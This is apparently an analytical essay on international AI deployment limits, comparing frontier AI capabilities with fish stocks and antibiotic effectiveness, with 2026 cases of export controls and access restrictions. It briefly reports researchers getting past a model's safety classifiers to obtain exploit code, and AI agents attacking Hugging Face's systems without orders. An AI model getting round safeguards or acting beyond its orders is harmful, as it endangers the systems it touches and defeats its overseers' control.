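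The lower figure of seven companies seems to be the number whose executives took part in the meeting. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives that number in its account of a communiqué from the Élysée, the French president's office. There is similar confusion over Japan. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts it as an endorser, but Canada's list does not include Japan among either the states or the later additions. Japan's prime minister attended the meeting, as did the British prime minister and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary.

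Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). If "everyone" includes the United States, that is an overstatement, because the United States did not sign the declaration. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had both signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

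The developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to help qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to strengthen internal oversight. Together with governments, they would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They would also improve early warning of serious incidents. Governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

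The commitment closest to a deployment limit is a promise about switching models off. ABC Color reports that developers would establish ways to interrupt their systems. BetaKit reports a stronger commitment, to shut the systems down when things go wrong. Under either account, the developer seems to decide when a problem is serious enough to act on, and the model is already in use by then.

The promises to publish are easier to check, because anyone could notice if a company released a model and no evaluation appeared in the repository. A company could still withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it wasn't.

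No one has announced a penalty for a breach. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement's contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He cited the industry's record with voluntary standards, which is a good reason for doubt. The repository, if it is ever built, would at least help future regulators.

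### The United States and China

The United States and China make most of the strongest models, so a limit without them would miss most of the models it was meant to cover. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the result more modestly, as an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks. By 11 November, Bessent was saying that a new AI dialogue with China had been launched, according to a report linked from Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

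An incident channel could matter in an emergency like the Hugging Face incident, even though it doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI. If an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese network without orders, US officials would need a quick way to tell Chinese officials that it was not a government operation, and some reason to expect to be believed. Scher and colleagues put secure channels of this kind in the second of their six stages towards a treaty.

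Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. In the interview, which Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes at length, Bessent described the understanding in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
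- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These rules differ. A drone that picked its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first and probably comply with the other two. None of them defines human involvement, so an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds could count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

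No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese version was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", in the wording of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts, and only Bessent's mentions military decisions. Xi was also proposing what the countries should do, while Bessent described something already settled.

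In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the White House announced this in a statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence that the two governments interpret it the same way.

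A breach would also be very hard to detect. A missile strike looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program chose the target, and the records that would show which are on military computers. The use of these systems is growing, and on 30 September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be an obvious occasion to put the understanding in writing.

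### Why the two governments resist broader limits

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He objects partly to international control itself and partly to its cost. After Shenzhen, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

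Bessent also made a security argument, telling CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". The claim about Chinese models is not true of all attacks, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were OpenAI's. His point about defence is stronger, because defenders do benefit from having the best models, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that secure critical software. But that supports deciding carefully who gets access, and a deployment limit could allow defensive use while restricting other uses.

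Bessent also said that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". This suggests the American government will consider limits it thinks won't weaken its competitive position. A limit on selling the strongest models would be a much harder request, since companies use those sales to pay for the next ones.

Chinese officials rarely reject limits so openly. Xi favoured coordination in his Shenzhen statement, and China signed the 2025 Paris statement that the United States refused. Chinese officials mostly object to restrictions that other countries impose on China. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, China said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hinder others from doing so.

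On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Such restrictions add to the suspicion, already voiced about Amodei's plan, that a shared limit would be meant to hold China back. So China's support for human control in principle is weak evidence that it would accept a specific cap.

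### The middle powers

Most signatures on the September and November texts come from middle powers, which are states with some diplomatic weight but no frontier AI company. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed both.

Canada is an example of a government with mixed motives. Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reports that Mark Carney, the prime minister, has urged the United States, China and France to join Canada in regulating AI, and that he described all four as being at the forefront of the technology. That overstates the position of Canada and France, since the models that caused the alarm in 2026 were American. Carney has also raised with other leaders the idea of a "technology stability" board. But when reporters asked Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic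 legislation.

Canada is putting $150 million into Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI and investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI company that signed the Paris Call. The government would then have a financial stake in a company it had promised to help hold to account.

Poorer and smaller states are also concerned about unequal access. The September call is for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but a limit on access could easily widen it. Under Project Glasswing, an American company chose who could use its strongest model, and a Kenyan bank or hospital had no obvious way to be included. Governments of such countries have good reason to prefer testing and shared information to a rule that reserves the best models for a few approved users.

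Britain joined neither text but is working on the same problems. On 12 November, it agreed with Norway to explore sharing methods for testing advanced models and developing AI for defence together, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in 2027.

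## Shared resources that run out with use

Governments have long tried to limit the use of things they share, such as fish stocks and effective antibiotics. Negotiators of an AI limit could learn from that experience, although AI capabilities differ from the sea in that a company can withhold them. How much they can learn depends on what kind of good each limit protects.

### Four kinds of good

A good is rival when one party's use leaves less for others, as when someone eats a loaf of bread. It is excludable when its holder can keep others from using it. The two properties combine to give four kinds of good:

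| | Easy to exclude others | Hard to exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: a fish stock |
| Not rival | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: a weather forecast |

Economists at first divided goods into only private and public. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalled in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), that she and Vincent Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. They also treated two properties as matters of degree: how easily people can be kept from using a good, and how much one person's use leaves less for others. Fencing a pasture, for example, makes it easier to keep people out.

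A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using and that leaves less for others when someone uses it. A fishing ground, for example, can belong to a government, a company, a village or nobody. The best-known argument about such resources concerns only those that nobody owns.

### Hardin's argument

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, asked his readers to imagine herdsmen who share a pasture. His argument runs as follows:

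1. The pasture is open to everyone and can feed only so many animals.
2. Each herdsman wants to gain as much as he can.
3. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, which Hardin counts as nearly +1.
4. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his own part of it is only a fraction of −1.
5. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. Everyone else reasons the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

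The figures need a small correction, because a gain of 1 and a total loss of 1 would leave the group no worse off. Suppose instead that an animal earns its owner g and does total damage D, which n herdsmen share equally. The owner gains by adding the animal if g is greater than D/n, but the group loses if D is greater than g. With ten herdsmen, each would add an animal that did nine times as much damage as it earned. The more people share the pasture, the more damage an animal can do before its owner loses by adding it.

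Hardin thought it useless to appeal to conscience, since herdsmen who held back would lose out to those who did not. He preferred private property or, where nobody could fence the resource, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as a tax that most of those affected had accepted. He believed that the oceans were already suffering from overuse, because maritime nations defended the freedom of the seas while driving species of fish and whales towards extinction. His main subject was human population, and he wanted to end the "freedom to breed", a proposal one can reject while accepting his reasoning about the pasture.

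### Ostrom's reply

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom showed that people often escape Hardin's trap. Real herdsmen can meet, agree on who may graze how many animals, and watch one another. Hardin's conclusion follows if the pasture is open to all and the herdsmen cannot change the rules. He later narrowed his claim, writing in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, his entry for Econlib's online encyclopedia, that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin.

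Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies for usable evidence. Of the 44 groups of inshore fishers they analysed, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. Eighteen of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems they examined performed well, a higher rate than among government-run systems. These were not random samples, and researchers may be more likely to write about groups with interesting rules. Even so, the cases refute the claim that ruin is inevitable.

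Ostrom first looked for particular rules that worked everywhere and had to give up. What the long-lasting systems had in common was more general:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who bear more of the cost get more of the benefit.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- Monitors who are users themselves, or who answer to the users, check both the catch and the state of the resource.
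- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, smaller bodies work within larger ones.

A later review covered more than 100 studies that tested these conditions, and about two-thirds supported Ostrom. Ostrom also found no group that relied on the "grim trigger", a threat common in theoretical models, in which everyone permanently stops showing restraint after a single breach.

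Laboratory experiments suggest that talking can reduce overuse of a shared resource. Eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, whose returns fell as the group put more into it. The group would have earned much more by putting 36 tokens in the shared investment than by putting in 64, the number theory predicted for selfish players. Without communication, the players put in even more than 64. When the players could talk, they overused the shared investment less, although nothing forced them to keep their promises.

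States that share an ocean can talk, and they are few enough to know one another. They have more trouble monitoring one another and imposing penalties, because each controls its own ships and no government has authority over all the states.

### A fishery in numbers

A simple model of a fish stock makes the cost of one breach easier to see. If S is the stock in tonnes, its yearly growth is

rS(1 − S/K)

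where r is the growth rate of a small stock and K is the largest stock that the sea can support. Let r be 0.4 and K be 1,000 tonnes. A stock of 100 tonnes grows by only 36 tonnes a year because there are few fish to breed, and a stock of 900 grows by the same amount because there is little food to spare. Growth is fastest halfway, at 500 tonnes, where it reaches 100 tonnes a year. That is the largest catch the fleets can take every year without shrinking the stock.

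Ten fleets therefore agree to take 10 tonnes each from a stock of 500. They could do so for ever. Now suppose one fleet takes 20 tonnes, so that the total catch is 110. Each year the stock gains its growth and loses the catch (figures rounded to the nearest tonne):

| Year | Growth | Total catch | Stock at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 490 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 480 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 470 |
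| 5 | 99 | 110 | 449 |
| 10 | 96 | 110 | 387 |
| 15 | 87 | 110 | 293 |
| 20 | 51 | 110 | 89 |
| 21 | 33 | 110 | 12 |
| 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 |

For the first few years, the stock loses about 10 tonnes a year and grows almost as fast as before. A fish survey could easily miss so small a change. After that the decline speeds up, because a smaller stock grows more slowly. It takes 15 years to lose the first 200 tonnes or so and only seven to lose the rest.

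The cheating fleet catches 420 tonnes in the first 21 years, which would have taken 42 years under the agreement. If it values next year's fish at 3.5 per cent less than this year's, it gains by cheating even if it knows exactly when the fishery will end. Each of the other fleets gets its 10 tonnes a year for 21 years and then almost nothing.

The stock would keep shrinking even if the cheating fleet went back to 10 tonnes after five years, because the total catch of 100 would still exceed the growth of 99. To bring the stock back to 500, the fleets would have to cut their total catch to 90 tonnes for about six years.

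A more cautious agreement would have protected the stock better. With a limit of 9 tonnes each, the stock would rise and settle at about 658 tonnes. If one fleet then doubled its catch, the total catch would be 99 tonnes, and the stock would settle at 550 tonnes instead of collapsing. If a second fleet did the same, the total would rise to 108 tonnes and eventually destroy the fishery. All ten fleets would catch slightly less under this limit, and the spare 10 tonnes would protect the stock against one dishonest fleet.

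### How antibiotics lose their effect

An antibiotic pill is a private good, since a pharmacist can refuse to sell it and only one patient can swallow it. The shared resource is the drug's effectiveness against the bacteria that cause disease. *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems* (Weldon, Liddell and colleagues, 2024) classes this effectiveness as a common-pool resource, because any use can reduce it for everyone else and access to it is hard to limit.

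Antibiotics lose effectiveness through natural selection. According to Laxminarayan and Brown (2000), in *Economics of Antibiotic Resistance*, roughly one bacterium in a million is resistant before anyone uses the drug. An infection of 100 million bacteria would include about 100 resistant ones. The antibiotic kills the others, leaving the resistant bacteria without competitors. The patient's immune system may kill them, but if it doesn't, they multiply and can spread to other people. Bacteria can also pass resistance to other species through plasmids, small packets of genetic material. Even a correct prescription can therefore do some harm, and an unnecessary one does the same harm without helping the patient.

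Little of that harm falls on the person who decides. Laxminarayan (2001) observes in *Fighting Antibiotic Resistance* that doctors understandably think of the benefit to the patient and not the risk to society. In the herdsmen example, n corresponds to the number of people who may one day need the drug, so the total damage can far exceed the benefit before a prescriber has any selfish reason to refuse. Weldon and colleagues cite an estimate that about 43 per cent of antibiotic prescriptions at American outpatient visits in 2015 were inappropriate or lacked a documented reason.

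Pharmacies, governments and drug companies also have weak incentives to conserve antibiotics. In Hoffman and Outterson's symposium *Antibiotic Resistance* (2015), the economist Aidan Hollis and Peter Maybarduk of the campaign group Public Citizen report that antibiotics sold without a prescription brought in 21 per cent of the revenue of urban pharmacies in northern Vietnam. They argue that governments set rules that are too lax because the benefits of using antibiotics are local while other countries suffer part of the harm. Even a company with a patent cannot fully protect its drug's effectiveness, because sales of other drugs can breed resistance to it (Eswaran and Gallini 2018).

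### When a drug recovers

Fish breed, but it is less obvious that a worn-out antibiotic can recover. It can if resistance has a fitness cost, which means that resistant bacteria do worse than ordinary ones when no antibiotic is present. Laxminarayan and Brown build this into a model of infection. Let w be the share of infections that are still sensitive to the drug, f the fraction of infected people who receive it, and c the fitness cost. Their equations imply that w changes at the rate

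w(1 − w)(c − f)

The drug loses effectiveness when f is greater than c and regains it when f is smaller. Its effectiveness stays constant when f equals c, so c is the equivalent of the sustainable catch.

If c is 0.05 and doctors treat a quarter of infected people, the share of sensitive infections would fall from 99 to 50 per cent in about 23 units of the model's time. If everyone then stopped using the drug, the share would take about 92 units to return to 99 per cent. These values are illustrative, but they agree with the real pattern that Laxminarayan and Brown describe, in which a drug regains its effectiveness much more slowly than it loses it. Resistance also returns faster when doctors start using the drug again.

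If c is zero, the drug's effectiveness never recovers and any use depletes it, so the drug is more like a nonrenewable resource, such as a mine, than a renewable one, such as a fishery.

Denmark provides evidence that an antibiotic's effectiveness can recover. Farmers there used avoparcin, an antibiotic related to the hospital drug vancomycin, to make animals grow faster until the government banned it in 1995. By 1998, vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a kind of gut bacteria, had fallen from over 80 per cent to under 5 per cent in poultry, as Anthony So and colleagues report in Hoffman and Outterson's symposium. But the ban did not prevent other kinds of resistance. MRSA, a bacterium that resists several antibiotics, became more common in Danish pigs, and imported meat and returning travellers brought in other resistant strains. Penicillin once cured gonorrhoea routinely, but by 2000 the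 disease had become almost completely resistant to it.

Antibiotic resistance also has a strong local component. Hollis and Maybarduk note that countries such as Sweden that restrained their use of antibiotics saw meaningful changes in resistance at home. A government that acts alone therefore gets some benefit, unlike an honest fleet in the model when another fleet cheats.

### The harm from too little treatment

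The comparison between antibiotics and fishing is weakest when a country goes without the drugs, because this doesn't necessarily help anyone in the way that a fleet catching nothing helps the fish stock. Weldon and colleagues explain that untreated infections spread, which gives resistant bacteria more chances to spread too. People who can't get a full course may take smaller doses or poor-quality drugs, which kill some of the bacteria and let the rest adapt.

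Infections that existing drugs could potentially treat cause an estimated 5.7 million deaths a year, compared with an estimated 1.27 million deaths directly attributable to drug resistance in 2019. The estimates come from different studies, so the ratio is rough, but the gap is large enough to matter. A rule that cut every country's drug use by the same percentage could cause more deaths than it prevented in places where patients already lack access to these drugs.

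For this reason, Weldon and colleagues count nine separate problems in antimicrobial resistance, and overuse is only one of them. Four are weakest-link problems, in which the outcome depends on the party that does least. Access to antibiotics is one, since untreated infections in one country can spread to others. Paying for new drugs is a different problem, because everyone benefits if somebody pays and each government would prefer that another government did.

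Supporters of the commons view mostly accept the point about access. Hollis and Maybarduk reject Hardin's first remedy, private property, on these grounds. A company with a permanent patent would have reason to make its drug last, but would do so by charging prices that poor patients couldn't pay. A tax on all antibiotics would affect poor patients in much the same way and would hardly deter insured ones. Hollis and Maybarduk would instead tax farm use and regulate medical use in ways that suit each country's clinics and laboratories.

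The philosopher Jonny Anomaly argues in *Combating Resistance* that only a well-designed treaty can overcome antibiotic resistance, and that such a treaty could still protect individual liberty and the autonomy of states. The second claim is more plausible for a tax on growth promoters for chickens than for a rule that might deny a sick person a drug. Governments have agreed to very few binding rules on antibiotics.

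### What a limit has to do

In the fishery, a limit divides a sustainable catch among the ten fleets. Biology sets the total at 100 tonnes or somewhat less but doesn't determine the shares. The fleets could divide the catch equally, by past catches, or by how many people each one feeds, and they will probably disagree about which is fair. For antibiotics, medical need is the obvious basis for setting shares, and some countries' shares should rise. If resistance to a drug doesn't make bacteria less fit, there is no sustainable total to divide. A limit can then only make the drug last longer and reserve it for the patients who need it most.

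The limit also has to bind every user. An eleventh fleet outside the agreement that took 10 tonnes a year would do as much damage as a member that doubled its catch, and the stock would be gone in the same 22 years. The members could offset its catch by cutting their own to about 9 tonnes each, but that would reward the newcomer for staying outside and encourage a twelfth fleet to do the same.

The limit also has no natural end. If the fleets kept to it for 50 years and then dropped it, an extra 10 tonnes a year would empty the sea just as quickly as at the start. New antibiotics can help, but drug regulators approved only 12 between 2017 and 2021, and ten of those belonged to classes that bacteria had already begun to resist. Jørgensen and Wernli (2016), in *Use antimicrobials wisely*, expect microbes to evolve resistance to any new class as well, so each new drug would need its own limit.

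## Capabilities that a holder can withhold

Fish stocks and antibiotics run down as people use them. A model does not wear out, and the company that built it can keep it on its own servers. From this one can argue that an AI limit has little in common with a fishing quota:

1. Using an AI capability leaves no less of it for others.
2. Whoever holds the capability can refuse access to it.
3. A limit therefore needs the consent of the few who hold the capability, rather than a quota for all who use it.

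An AI capability is a club good, like a film in a half-empty cinema, if one party's use leaves no less for others and its holder can withhold it. States could then limit it by persuading a handful of companies and their governments, which would be much easier than policing every fishing boat or prescription. The first condition very nearly holds, but the second holds only for a time, and the length of that time determines how many parties must join a limit.

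### Use without loss

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes running the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Together the runs cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Repeated use did not weaken the model, and with enough chips, Anthropic could have sold the same capability to a thousand customers at once without weakening it for any of them.

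A fishing quota works because the total catch does the damage. With AI, who uses a capability and for what matter more than how often it is used. A bank can search its own software for flaws a million times without hurting anyone, while one successful attack on a hospital could hurt many people. Quantity still matters somewhat because an attacker running more copies of a model can make more attempts, so a cap on compute could reduce attacks, though it wouldn't conserve a resource as a fishing quota does.

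### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. The company let the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing repair their software first and promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

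Mythos Preview was a large step up from its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic report that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to run code on someone else's machine and had a complete attack by morning. These claims could also serve as publicity for Anthropic, but publicity was probably not its only aim, because it did not sell the model to everyone.

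A handful of people in a private online forum got around the restriction on access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). The group used details of Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was running. Hackers had earlier obtained those details from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group used the model regularly for two weeks, though apparently not for cyberattacks.

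This was a failure to control access, and it was fairly easy to repair. The weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its suppliers ran, so the company could lock the intruders out once it found them. The episode suggests that giving access to 50 organisations in practice means giving it to everyone who works for them or for their contractors.

The list also grew, to about 200 firms by early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). In October, Anthropic opened a three-tier access programme to which any qualifying security team could apply. The company had always planned to widen access, since its stated aim was to let its users have models of this class safely and at scale. Mythos Preview is good evidence that a holder can withhold a capability for some months, but not that a company would do so for years while its competitors caught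 up.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version with fewer safeguards, on 9 June. The following Friday, it received a US government directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

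The order was a form of export control. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, wrote that Anthropic would need a licence even for a "domestic transfer" of the models.

Anthropic responded to the order, which was aimed at foreigners, by withdrawing a public product from all users, including Americans, in an evening. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises other developers to consider whether they need controls that establish who their users are. An international limit that treated users differently by country would need the same controls.

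The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

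Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so there is reason for some caution about its tests. If the results are accurate, the order withheld Fable 5 but not the capability that had worried the government, because anyone who lost access to the model on Friday could have found the same flaws with a competitor's model the next day.

The government relented in two steps:

- On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Wingrove and Metz quote. The partners were a small group of American cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.
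- On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day. A Reuters report, carried as The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, lists what the company had agreed to. It would look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

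Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, whereas Fable 5 depended on safeguards that had to work against anyone who tried to trick them. Withholding a model from all but a few people is a much firmer barrier than releasing it and withholding some of its functions.

Fable 5's main barrier is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. As a safety margin, they also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic believes every bypass reported by the end of June fell within this margin. After the order, it trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts more ordinary programming work. The company thinks it is probably impossible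 to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. If so, a developer can make a function in a public model hard to reach but cannot withhold it completely.

A government can make a holder withhold a capability even when the holder disagrees, so the government's consent may be the one that matters. Anthropic had argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product, and that applying that standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, without needing an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

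An earlier American attempt at such a rule never took effect. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, because restricting them would achieve little when foreigners could already download a model at least as capable. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, just before most of it was due to apply. This is why The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) could describe the June order as the first major use of American export controls on AI models themselves. The order covered use of the models as well as possession of the weights, but it had no exception for capabilities already available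 elsewhere.

### How others get the capability anyway

A company can withhold only its own copy of a capability. Others may obtain the capability in at least four ways, and the company can influence only some of them.

The simplest way a holder can lose control of a capability is for someone else to publish the weights of an equally good model. GLM-5.2, released in 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, is a strong open-weight model. The June order could never have worked on it, because other people would still have copies even if Z.ai deleted all of its own. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.ai, signed the Seoul commitments on dangerous models in 2024, but it has still published strong models.

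A developer can also copy a model through its outputs. In distillation, the developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry did not prove this, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Models can also give similar answers for innocent reasons, such as training on web pages that quote other models. If distillation does explain part of the progress of open models, restricting access to a model limits copying as well as use, because competitors cannot train on answers they never receive. When a model is sold to the public, competitors can collect its answers and train on them even if its safeguards hold.

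Theft of a model's weights is a worse failure than the leak of Mythos Preview, because a thief with the weights no longer needs the company's servers. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer might not notice for months.

Finally, another developer may arrive at the same capability without copying anyone. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's ability to attack software emerged, without specific training, from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which every frontier developer is pursuing. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, in its April evaluation, expected comparable models to follow soon. Withholding Mythos Preview gained Anthropic little time against its nearest rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 went on to complete the institute's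 simulated network as often as Mythos Preview had at first.

OpenAI could also have withheld its model, so rediscovery by a closed developer adds one more holder whose consent a limit needs. If an open-weight developer rediscovers the capability and publishes it, everyone becomes a holder, and a limit can no longer rely on holders' consent. The capability is then a public good in the economist's sense, even if its uses are harmful. It is never a common-pool resource like a fish stock, because one person's use leaves no less for others.

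### How far behind open models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated a gap of three months, so open models have fallen slightly further behind on this measure.

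The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills and found the opposite trend, with the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowing. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, produced an estimate within the new range. It judged GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, about half a year before GLM-5.2.

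Both trends can be real, since a model may catch up in one skill while falling behind in others. AISI's figure is more relevant to a limit on cyber capabilities. But all of these estimates rest on test scores, and developers who tune a model to do well in tests can make it look closer to the frontier than it is in practical work.

With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between early August and early November 2026. This is a projection from other models, and an unusually large advance may take longer to match. It suggests that a company that withholds a capability on its own can keep it from competitors' customers for a few weeks and from the general public for perhaps half a year.

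A limit would have to include the developers just behind the frontier, as well as those at it, to last longer. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. An agreement among only the current holders of a capability would therefore leave out the companies most likely to end the limit.

### The weakest link

Suppose that each holder keeps to a limit with probability 0.95 in any year, and that the holders behave independently. The chance that all of them keep to it is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each holder. For three holders, this is 0.95^3, or about 0.86. For ten, it is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Over t years, n holders all comply with probability 0.95^(nt):

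| Holders | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Each holder here is quite trustworthy, keeping its promise 19 years in 20. Yet at least one of ten such holders would probably break its promise within two years, and almost certainly within ten. For ten holders to do as well as three, each would need an annual compliance probability of about 0.985, which means cutting its chance of a breach by more than two-thirds.

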